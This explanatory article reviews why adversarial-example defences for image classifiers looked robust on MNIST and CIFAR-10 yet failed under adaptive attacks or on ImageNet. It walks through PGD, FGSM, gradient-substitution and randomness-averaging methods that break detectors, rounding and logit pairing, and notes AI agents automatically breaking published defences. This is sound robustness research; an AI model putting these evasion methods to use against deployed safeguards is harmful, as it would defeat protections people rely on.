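# Why adversarial defences that work on small datasets fail to scale to large real-world datasets

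## What is an adversarial defence, and what does it mean for one to scale?

An adversarial defence is a method of protecting a machine-learning model against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually slightly, to make the model get them wrong. Alterations to images are often too faint for a person to see. Researchers showed in 2004 that adversarial examples could fool spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute them for neural networks, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Thousands of papers on attacks and defences followed, and many of the defences did far better on small, simple sets of test images than on larger ones.

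In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt two detectors, programs that try to flag altered images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the detectors caught about 98% of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the same approach caught 70% only by also flagging 40% of the harmless images. The detectors' inventors had never claimed success on photographs. The attacker in these tests did not know that a detector was there, and one who did know got past both detectors, even on digits. Still, the approach was already too inaccurate to be useful on CIFAR-10, which is itself a tiny dataset.

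### Budgets and accuracy

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers from 0 to 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green, blue) for a colour one. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x to make the model mislabel x + δ. Without a limit on δ this would be trivial, since the attacker could paste in a different picture. Researchers therefore choose a norm, which measures the size of δ, and a perturbation budget ε, which that size may not exceed.

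Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any one value. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps in which computers usually store brightness. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change only one value by 0.5, or every value by about 0.009.

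The norm and budget are part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows and may change. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it queries and read the answers. NIST calls black-box attacks more practical, but researchers mostly test defences against white-box attacks to measure the worst case.

Two scores describe a defended model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the attacker's budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended models, that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general)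 even for a network with a single layer. Researchers instead report accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where theirs failed. So if a defence scores 90% in one paper and 20% in another, the second paper may have used harder images or just a better attack.

### Adversarial training, and one step of PGD

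The most studied defence is adversarial training: attack the model while it is still learning, and teach it the right labels for the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, which is to hold the weights fixed and find the perturbation that hurts most. The minimum outside is the trainer's, who looks for weights that keep even this worst-case loss low on average. Set ε to zero and ordinary training is what remains.

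For the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small update:

x′ ← project( x′ + α · sign(∇L) )

If a value in a CIFAR-10 photograph is 100 out of 255 and the budget is 8, PGD can change it to anything from 92 to 108. It starts the value at a random point in that range, say 103. The gradient ∇L then gives the direction in which changing each of the image's 3,072 values would raise the loss, and how steeply, but PGD uses only the direction, given by the sign. If the sign is positive, our value rises by the step size α, here 2, to 105, while every other value moves by 2 in its own direction. PGD then computes a new gradient at the altered image and repeats the step. Two more positive signs take the value to 107 and then 109, which is over budget, so the projection puts it back to 108. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues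 (2024), also requires the altered image to stay on the scale from 0 to 1, so a fully black pixel can only get lighter.

Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps for every CIFAR-10 training image. For MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 under a budget of 0.3. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so seven-step training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The extra computation becomes burdensome with large images.

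PGD may not find the maximum loss, because the loss has many separate peaks and the attack could stop on a low one. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence is decent, but it comes only from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

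The digit network reached 98.8% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy fell as the attack got stronger: 95.6% against a single large step, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, the same training method gave 45.8% robust accuracy and 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% clean accuracy under ordinary training. The model misclassified more than half of the attacked photographs, even though the attacker could change each pixel by only about a tenth as much as on the digits.

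### The other families, and how to test them

A detector's task is easier in principle than an adversarially trained model's, because a detector only has to flag an adversarial example, not label it correctly. Its performance is described by two rates: the true positive rate, or share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate, or share of harmless inputs it flags by mistake. Neither rate is enough by itself, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack but also flags every harmless input. Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. The 40% in the CIFAR-10 test falls far short of that standard.

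Correction, also called purification, tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier, such as by blurring the image or rebuilding it with a generative model. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated radius alters the prediction. The best-known certified method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. NIST lists three classes of defence as having proved resilient, and they do not include detection or correction. The three are adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of the network directly.

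They are missing largely because they failed when tested properly. A defence can defeat a particular attack without making the model any harder to fool. Xiao and colleagues, for example, replaced a standard component of the network with one that makes the network's output jump at the slightest change in input. This makes the gradients useless, so PGD fails, but the adversarial examples still exist. Croce and colleagues tested this model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, each run on the images that the previous ones failed to break: two variants of PGD, one attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and one that uses no gradients. Robust accuracy was 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that the gradient-free attack was doing suspiciously well, and when they gave it 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.4%.

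This is why researchers insist on adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, even though almost all of these had come with some adaptive evaluation. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this adjustment.

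AutoAttack is therefore a compromise that makes hundreds of models comparable but leaves some out. The RobustBench leaderboard excludes defences that have random components, have zero gradients, or run a search each time they classify an input. The last rule excludes some correction methods entirely.

### The datasets

Four image collections carry most of the research.

| Dataset | Content | Values per image | Classes | Images | Images per class | Common ℓ∞ budget |
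|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28 grey handwritten digits | 784 | 10 | 70,000 | 7,000 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 colour photographs | 3,072 | 10 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 8/255 (0.031) |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 colour photographs | 3,072 | 100 | 60,000 | 600 | 8/255 (0.031) |
| ImageNet | colour photographs, usually 224×224 | 150,528 | 1,000 | about 1.2 million | about 1,200 | 4/255 (0.016) |

ImageNet has twenty times as many images as CIFAR-10 but only about a fifth as many per class, so a model has fewer examples from which to learn each kind of object.

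*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the leaderboard scores of 186 adversarially trained models. Under the ℓ∞ budgets in the table, the CIFAR-10 models average 87.5% clean and 53.4% robust accuracy, the CIFAR-100 models 66.6% and 32.1%, and the ImageNet models 73.1% and 46.7%. The ImageNet averages are not directly comparable with the CIFAR ones, because the ImageNet attacker has half the budget and the networks are different. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are easier to compare because they have the same image size, number of images and attack budget. Average robust accuracy is 21 points lower on CIFAR-100, but the dataset has both ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images per class, so the drop can't be attributed to either change alone.

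### Three things that "scaling" can mean

When people say a defence "does not scale", they may mean that it works less well on larger and more complex inputs, with more training examples, or on more varied inputs once the system is in use. These changes do not all affect a defence's performance in the same direction.

Training on more examples of the same task generally makes a model more robust. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, surveyed 77 papers on how data affects robustness and found that a model needs more training examples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises work on CIFAR-10 in which robustness rose with the size of the model and of the training set, then levelled off near 90%. It levelled off partly because some of the attacked images no longer match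 their labels and fool people too. Poor synthetic images also limit the gain from adding data.

Larger and more complex inputs usually make robustness harder to achieve. According to Xiong and colleagues, a robust model needs more examples when each input has more values, and robustness falls when classes lie close together, because a small change can then move an image from one class into another. Much of the theory behind this uses artificial data far simpler than photographs, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Xiong and colleagues also report that splitting a broad class such as "animal" into "cat" and "dog" may improve robustness, so adding classes does not necessarily reduce it.

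The term "small dataset" is confusing because it can mean either a simple dataset or one with too few examples for its task. MNIST is simple, and its 7,000 examples of each digit are plenty for the task. CIFAR-100 is much harder and has 600 examples per class. Extra data does not explain why a defence that works on MNIST fails on ImageNet, since ten million more pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 objects would probably improve a CIFAR-10 defence. ImageNet is a harder problem, with a thousand classes at 224×224 pixels, and its 1.2 million training images may or may not be enough to make up for that.

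A defence also has to handle the variety of inputs and attacks it meets in use. A benchmark score can miss this entirely, since the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images. A deployed system receives screenshots, scans, badly lit images and objects that belong to none of its classes, and a detector has to let all of these through while stopping the attacks. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without computing any gradients, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was not meant to cover such changes.

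## Why did early defences look strong on handwritten digits?

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them, including the two that caught about 98% of attacks on digits but did badly on photographs. Some of the ten relied on peculiarities of MNIST that photographs lack. Others had never worked on any dataset, and looked strong only because their inventors had tested them against weak attacks. These two explanations need separating, because a defence can only fail to scale if it worked on digits in the first place.

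### Ten detectors against three attackers

Carlini and Wagner gave their attackers three levels of knowledge. An unaware attacker fools the classifier without knowing there is a detector. A fully informed attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights, and searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, attacks the substitute, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

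All three use the same basic attack, which has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

Here ‖x′ − x‖² is the squared ℓ2 distance between the altered image x′ and the original x. The loss ℓ gets smaller as the classifier's score for the chosen label rises above its scores for other labels, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. A fully informed attacker changes ℓ so that it also penalises detection.

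An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image nearly always succeeds eventually, so Carlini and Wagner judged a defence by how much more it forced the attacker to change the image. With no defence, the average distance between the original and altered images was 2.05 on MNIST but only 0.169 on CIFAR-10, even though a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values.

| Detector | Unaware attacker, MNIST | Unaware attacker, CIFAR-10 | Fully informed attacker |
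|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | catches 98.5% | catches 70% at 40% false positives | always succeeds; distance up 10% on MNIST, under 5% on CIFAR-10 |
| Separate yes/no network | catches 98% | catches 70% at 40% false positives | much the same |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | – | catches 81% at 28% false positives | distance up 34% on CIFAR-10, change still invisible |
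| Principal components of the image | works | no detectable difference | evades it |
| Classifier that uses only the main principal components | – | – | less distance than for an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | catches 62% at 37% false positives | catches 56% at 40% false positives | – |
| Statistical test on batches of images | fails with 100 images | fails with 10,000 images | – |
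| Density of similar training images | works | fails | distance up from 2.05 to 3.81 on MNIST |
| Uncertainty under dropout | catches 75% | catches 95% | distance up from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, and fivefold on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | undoes 80% of the weakest attacks | – | no extra distance |

To build the detectors in the top two rows, the defender first makes adversarial examples by attacking an ordinary classifier. The defender then uses them either to retrain the classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial images or to train a separate network to tell altered images from unaltered ones. To get past either detector on MNIST, a fully informed attacker had to change the image only about 10% more than with no detector. A partly informed attacker beat the extra-class detector 98% of the time by changing the image only 4% more.

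A detector can also score well because the attack in the test is weak. The detector that reads the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of CIFAR-10 images made with two simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's own attack, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of harmless images. The dataset was the same, so only the attack can explain the drop. The detector based on principal components of inner layers was originally tested on ImageNet rather than a small dataset. There it caught 80% of images from an older attack, with no false positives at its first stage. When it was tested on handwritten digits against the stronger attack, that stage flagged 37% of the harmless digits, and the full detector flagged 92% of them.

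A defence can also look strong when it is compared with a weak network. One group discarded most of the detail in each digit, keeping only the 25 patterns that vary most across the dataset. This made their network nearly three times as hard to attack as the same network with all 784 patterns. But they used an old-fashioned fully connected network. Carlini and Wagner found that almost any ordinary convolutional network, the standard type for images, was more accurate and harder to attack than the defended network, even without a defence of its own.

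Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their inventors believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

### Artefacts of MNIST

The principal-component detector is a good example of a defence that worked on digits for the wrong reason. Principal component analysis rewrites every image as a sum of patterns, and ranks the patterns by how much images differ in them. The detector's inventors had noticed that adversarial digits put unusual weight on the lowest-ranked patterns. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this and traced the cause:

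1. The makers of MNIST centred each digit on a larger blank grid, so the pixels around the border are almost always exactly 0.
2. Patterns made of border pixels therefore hardly vary between digits, and the analysis ranks them last. The last 74 of the 784 patterns account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation.
3. A typical attack changes any pixel that helps it, including pixels on the border, and leaves some of these slightly above 0.
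4. The altered digit now has weight on patterns that are almost entirely absent from real digits, and the detector flags it.

In effect, the detector checks whether the border is black. An attacker can evade it by changing only the high-ranked patterns, which leaves the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images on CIFAR-10, where the photographs fill the whole frame. Tuning could not have made this detector work on photographs, because a border that isn't black is not a property of adversarial examples.

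The density detector failed for a less obvious reason. It uses the classifier's last hidden layer, which turns an image x into a list of numbers h(x) that summarises its content. If the classifier labels x as a 7, the detector compares h(x) with h(s) for every training image s of a 7:

density(x) = average over s of exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² )

Each term is near 1 when the two summaries are close together and near 0 when they are far apart, and σ sets what counts as close. An image that resembles many training 7s gets a high density, and the detector flags any image whose density is below a threshold. The method relies on adversarial images landing in sparse regions, away from the training examples of the class they imitate.

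Adversarial images did have a lower density on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of them had a higher density than the photographs they came from. Any threshold that flags one of those adversarial images also flags its original, so no threshold could make the detector work. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the method amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the training images closest to it, and that this type of classifier was already known to resist attacks on MNIST. A fully informed attacker could still succeed on MNIST, but had to nearly double the distance between the adversarial image and the original, to the point where people begin to notice the change. Of the ten detectors, this one best fits the pattern of a defence that works on small data and fails on larger data.

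Dropout uncertainty went the other way. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units. This detector runs the classifier about 30 times with different units off, and measures how much the answers vary:

U(x) = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²

F(x) is the list of class probabilities from one run. If all the runs agree, U is 0. If half the runs give probability 1 to "cat" and the other half give it to "dog", the average of the squared lengths is 1, the squared length of the average is 0.5, and U is the difference, 0.5. The detector flagged any input with U above 0.02.

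The detector based on dropout, which randomly thins a network, caught 75% of attacks that didn't take it into account on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, so digits are not always the easier case. Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed to evade it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. They then searched for images that fooled many randomly thinned networks at once, and this succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the attacker had to change the image five times as much as with no defence, but the change was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten defences they tested that they had not completely broken.

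### Rounding pixels to black or white

Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image is a much simpler defence than any of these, and it does well on MNIST. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains that this works because over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are already exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

Attacks on MNIST are usually allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.3. A background pixel at 0.02 can rise to at most 0.32, which still rounds to 0, and a pixel in the middle of a stroke at 0.97 can fall only to 0.67, which still rounds to 1. Rounding removes the whole perturbation in both cases. To change a rounded pixel, the attacker has to push its original value across 0.5, which is possible only if it started between 0.2 and 0.8. About 47 of the 784 pixels (6%) are in that range, mostly along the edges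 of strokes.

A mid-grey pixel at 0.45 rounds to 0, but an attacker who adds 0.06 makes it 0.51, which rounds to 1. Rounding has turned a barely visible change into the largest change possible. It also destroys information when nobody is attacking, because pixels as different as 0.45 and 0.02 both become 0. Handwritten digits lose little because they have few mid-grey pixels, but colour photographs have many, and rounding their red, green and blue values leaves only eight possible colours.

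Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues added rounding to a standard network with no adversarial training. Under a many-step white-box attack with a budget of 0.3, the network's error rate was at most 11.4%, about the same as that of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the attacks were not identical. Using a wider range of attacks, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) also found, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, that the best defence then known performed "not much better than simple input binarization".

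An attack can fail against a rounding model even when the model isn't robust, as the next part shows, so a proof of robustness is better evidence than a score against attacks. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) provided such a proof in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They rounded the MNIST images and trained a network with a certified method. The network had 97.65% clean accuracy, and they could prove that no attack within the budget would raise its error above 3.00%. On the original MNIST images, the same method could only guarantee an error of at most 37.70%, and on CIFAR-10 the bound was higher still. The robustness on rounded digits was therefore real, and a theorem about idealised binary data supports the same conclusion.

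Ding and colleagues also tested whether the distribution of pixel values matters by itself. They blurred MNIST digits to create more greys, and pushed CIFAR-10 values towards 0 and 1 with the formula

x̂ = sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

With p = 2 nothing changes. With p = 8, a value of 0.6 becomes about 0.83, and as p grows every value approaches 0 or 1. The pictures still show the same things, and ordinary networks classified the different versions about equally well. But when Ding and colleagues adversarially trained a network on each version and attacked it on that same version, robust accuracy differed significantly between versions. This is better evidence than a comparison of MNIST with CIFAR-10, which differ in many ways at once. Ding and colleagues looked for a full explanation but did not find one.

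Even on digits, this robustness covers only changes measured by the ℓ∞ norm. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues rotated the digits by 20° before attacking them, and accuracy fell to 65% for both the rounding network and the one from Mądry and colleagues. Without an attack, the rotation caused errors on less than 5% of images. When they also flipped five random pixels per image before attacking, accuracy fell below 50%. Schott and colleagues found that the perturbations needed to fool the adversarially trained network could be as small as those needed to fool an undefended one, when measured by straight-line distance or by the number of changed pixels. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, had already fooled the same network with images that looked barely altered but had some pixels changed by more than the 0.3 limit.

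Rounding can also make a model too stable. An extra stroke drawn in a grey of 0.45 could turn a digit into a different one to a human eye, but rounding deletes the stroke, so the model keeps giving the old label with full confidence. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows this on MNIST with pairs of images that people label differently but that become identical once rounded. The rounding model in that test resists ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.5, so it looks excellent by the usual measure.

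### Obfuscated gradients

Rounding also removes the gradient that PGD follows, which explains many of the other early successes. If a pixel moves from 0.45 to 0.46, its rounded value stays at 0 and the loss doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. A tester who runs PGD on a rounding model will report nearly perfect robustness on any dataset, including photographs, even though a change of 0.06 is enough to flip a mid-grey pixel's rounded value.

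In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this effect obfuscated gradients and described three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step like rounding. Stochastic gradients come from defences with random components, where the gradient from one run is a poor predictor of the gradient in the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence feeds an image through a network many times, which makes the gradient too small or too large to use.

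Attackers can get round each form. For shattered gradients, the attacker runs the defended model unchanged to get the loss, but computes the gradient with a smooth function in place of the step that causes the problem. If that step rounds pixel values, the smooth function can return them unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many attack steps it still leads to an adversarial example. For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. For repeated processing, the attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of variables that avoid the long chain of computation, or use a stand-in function again.

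Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly, each under the threat model stated in its paper.

One of the six, thermometer encoding, is a finer version of rounding. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. Athalye and colleagues reduced these to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training by itself gets close to 50%, so adding the encoding lowered robust accuracy. This happened because the encoding weakened the attack used in training, so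 the network was never trained against a strong one.

The original results contained evidence that the white-box attack was faulty. It left accuracy at 80%, while a black-box attack, which used adversarial images made against a different model, cut it to 67%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a working white-box attack should have done at least as well. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a faulty attack: a single-step attack beats a many-step one, random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, allowing larger changes to the image doesn't help the attacker, or allowing unlimited changes fails to bring accuracy to zero.

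These results count against the idea that early defences worked on small datasets and then failed to scale. Six of the seven defences were originally tested on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and without adversarial training all six ended up with accuracies between 0% and 9%. Both ImageNet defences fell to 0%, including one that resized and padded each image at random. Its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack on it as computationally impossible. The seventh defence, tested on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy. It redraws each digit with a generative model, and Athalye and colleagues argue that it would also score 0% if it worked exactly as intended, because their best attack failed only due to imperfections in the redrawing.

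Most of the early defences had therefore never worked. This was harder to notice on MNIST because a few of the methods that scored well there, such as rounding and the density detector, did have a real effect on digits.

### Re-evaluations since 2018

The pattern continued after researchers knew about it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective by 2025, and that useless gradients were the most common reason for the mistaken claims. Testing has become stricter, though. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), AutoAttack significantly lowered the scores of many models that researchers had trusted.

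AutoAdvExBench, which Tramèr co-wrote, also tests whether AI systems can break defences. In 2020, he and his colleagues had concluded that nobody could automate this work. From about 612,000 papers, Carlini and colleagues picked 211 that proposed reasonably distinct defences and had published code. They could get the code of only 46 to run within a few hours' effort, mostly because of outdated software. Those 46 papers contained 51 defences, and the team added 24 more that Google had rewritten in simple code for a course. An AI agent succeeds if it cuts a model's accuracy to less than half of what it is on unaltered inputs. The strongest group of agents broke 87% of the teaching versions and 37% of the originals.

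The other 63% of defences are not necessarily robust. In an earlier round of tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. The agents also date from 2025, and newer ones would probably break more defences. Still, the result weakens the 2020 conclusion. A defence's inventor can now get a first adaptive attack with little effort, although a failed attack is only weak evidence that the defence is robust.

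Useless gradients can also appear by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports attacks on networks that classify images from voting ballots. Some of these networks gave one answer a probability that the computer rounded to exactly 1. The computed gradient was then zero, so the undefended networks looked robust until the researchers changed the loss function used in the attack.

Some recent defences pass the test. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and then restore an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and attacks that used stand-in gradients. Another, CRDR, kept most of its accuracy against all of these attacks. The attack that used CRDR's true gradients was also the strongest or nearly the strongest against it, as expected when gradients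 are sound, although stand-in gradients sometimes worked better at a large perturbation budget of 16/255.

The literature review *Auto-ART* (2026) still describes the problem as evolving. It cites work showing that some settings of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, hide gradients and inflate the measured robustness. It also cites cases where attack software computed gradients incorrectly in tests of purification with diffusion models, which remove noise from an image in many small steps. According to the review, no single procedure yet covers fixed defences, random defences, and systems that combine images with text or take actions.

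Researchers have made the same mistake with defences against model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct a model's private training images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that these defences often change the gradients the attacks rely on, but that researchers still test them with fixed attacks. Simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially more private information against most of the defences.

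Adversarial training held up in the 2018 tests, with 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts it among the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks. The same paper notes that it scales poorly with model size, protects only against the kind of perturbation used in training, and lowers clean accuracy. Athalye and colleagues also warned in 2018 that researchers had found it difficult to make adversarial training work on ImageNet at all.

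## What happened when adversarial training was taken to ImageNet?

According to *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), researchers had previously studied defences only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin and his colleagues adversarially trained Inception v3, a leading image network of the time, on ImageNet. The defence worked very well against one-step attacks but poorly against an attack that took more than one step.

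### Single-step training

PGD needs a new gradient for every step, which is expensive with large images and a large network. Kurakin and colleagues therefore trained on single-step attacks. The best known of these, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and moves every value in the image by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" mainly used an attack that moves an image towards the label the network assigns the lowest probability. It replaced 16 of the 32 images in each training batch with adversarial versions. It also drew a new limit for each image on how much each pixel could change, up to 16/255 of the pixel range, because a network trained with one fixed limit became robust only at that limit.

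The table gives the share of ImageNet validation images that each network still classified correctly under attack.

| Attack used in the test | Network | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Single-step | adversarially trained | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Many-step | ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Many-step | adversarially trained | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

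The defended network scored 77.6% on unaltered images and did almost as well against the single-step attack. It scored 1.5% against the many-step attack at 16/255, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network.

A single-step attack assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line from the original image to the limit of the allowed change. Training on it shows the network one altered version of each image, and the network can classify that version correctly and still misclassify others nearby. A many-step attack corrects its direction at each step and finds those others. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step attacks, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

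They also found that a network trained and tested on FGSM could classify adversarial images more accurately than unaltered ones, even though the attack is meant to make images harder. They called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so an attacked photograph of a cat carries a pattern that depends on the label "cat". Because the attack takes only one step, the pattern is simple and predictable, and the network learns to identify the label from it. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the correct label, or when it took many steps.

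Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking had also occurred on MNIST. An older adversarially trained digit network leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images at a perturbation budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed this flaw in the test because the attack caused far more errors on MNIST than the leaked labels hid.

Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues proposed in 2017, kept the fast attacks but generated some of them against other, already trained networks. This was meant to help against black-box attackers, who also have to work from another network. It reached 66.6% accuracy on ImageNet against black-box attacks, but the networks used to make those attacks had been adversarially trained on attacks of at most one or two steps. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) instead made the adversarial images with a network trained on many-step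 attacks. Accuracy fell to 47.1% on these images and was 1.3% against white-box attacks.

### Logit pairing and its re-evaluation

Kannan and colleagues were also the first to report that PGD training, as Mądry and colleagues had used it on small images, could converge on ImageNet. They trained on a mixture of unaltered and attacked images and raised robust accuracy under white-box attacks of up to 16/255 from the previous best of 1.5% to 3.9%.

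They then added a second idea. A classifier's logits are the raw scores it gives each class before it turns them into probabilities. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give an image x and its attacked version x′ the same label, but the network isn't told that the two are versions of one picture. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty when their logits differ:

total loss = adversarial training loss + λ · average distance between f(x) and f(x′)

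Here f(x) is the list of logits and λ sets the weight of the penalty. On MNIST, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 93.2% to 96.4% at a budget of 0.3. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 46.9% at a budget of 12/255. On ImageNet it rose from 3.9% to 27.9%, the first large gain reported on that dataset.

The attacks behind the 27.9% were fairly weak. Kannan and colleagues used 40 steps on MNIST but at most 10 on ImageNet, each of up to 2/255. With a budget of 16/255, a pixel value that starts at one end of its allowed range needs 16 such steps to reach the other. All the ImageNet attacks were also targeted, so the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any of the 999 wrong labels.

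A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the released test code's default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps. Under targeted attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255, the model's accuracy was 0.6%, and it gave the attacker's chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. Under untargeted attacks, its accuracy was 0.1%.

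The 27.9% and the 0.6% may come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues accepted the new result, but told Engstrom and colleagues that their own published figures came from other models, which they had not released and were still investigating. There is still strong reason to doubt the 27.9%, because the released model was trained with the same method and the original attacks were so short.

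Engstrom and colleagues also looked at why the short attacks had failed. They plotted the loss around individual test images and found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss near the original image. PGD needed more steps to maximise the loss, but it succeeded, and at 16/255 the accuracy of both the defended and undefended networks fell to nearly 0%. The defence had slowed the attack without removing the adversarial examples, much as obfuscated gradients do.

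They traced part of the problem to differences between the training and the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. Kannan and colleagues trained partly on unaltered images and also used targeted attacks during training. A targeted attack searches for the perturbation that makes one chosen wrong label most likely, which may not be the perturbation that increases the model's loss most.

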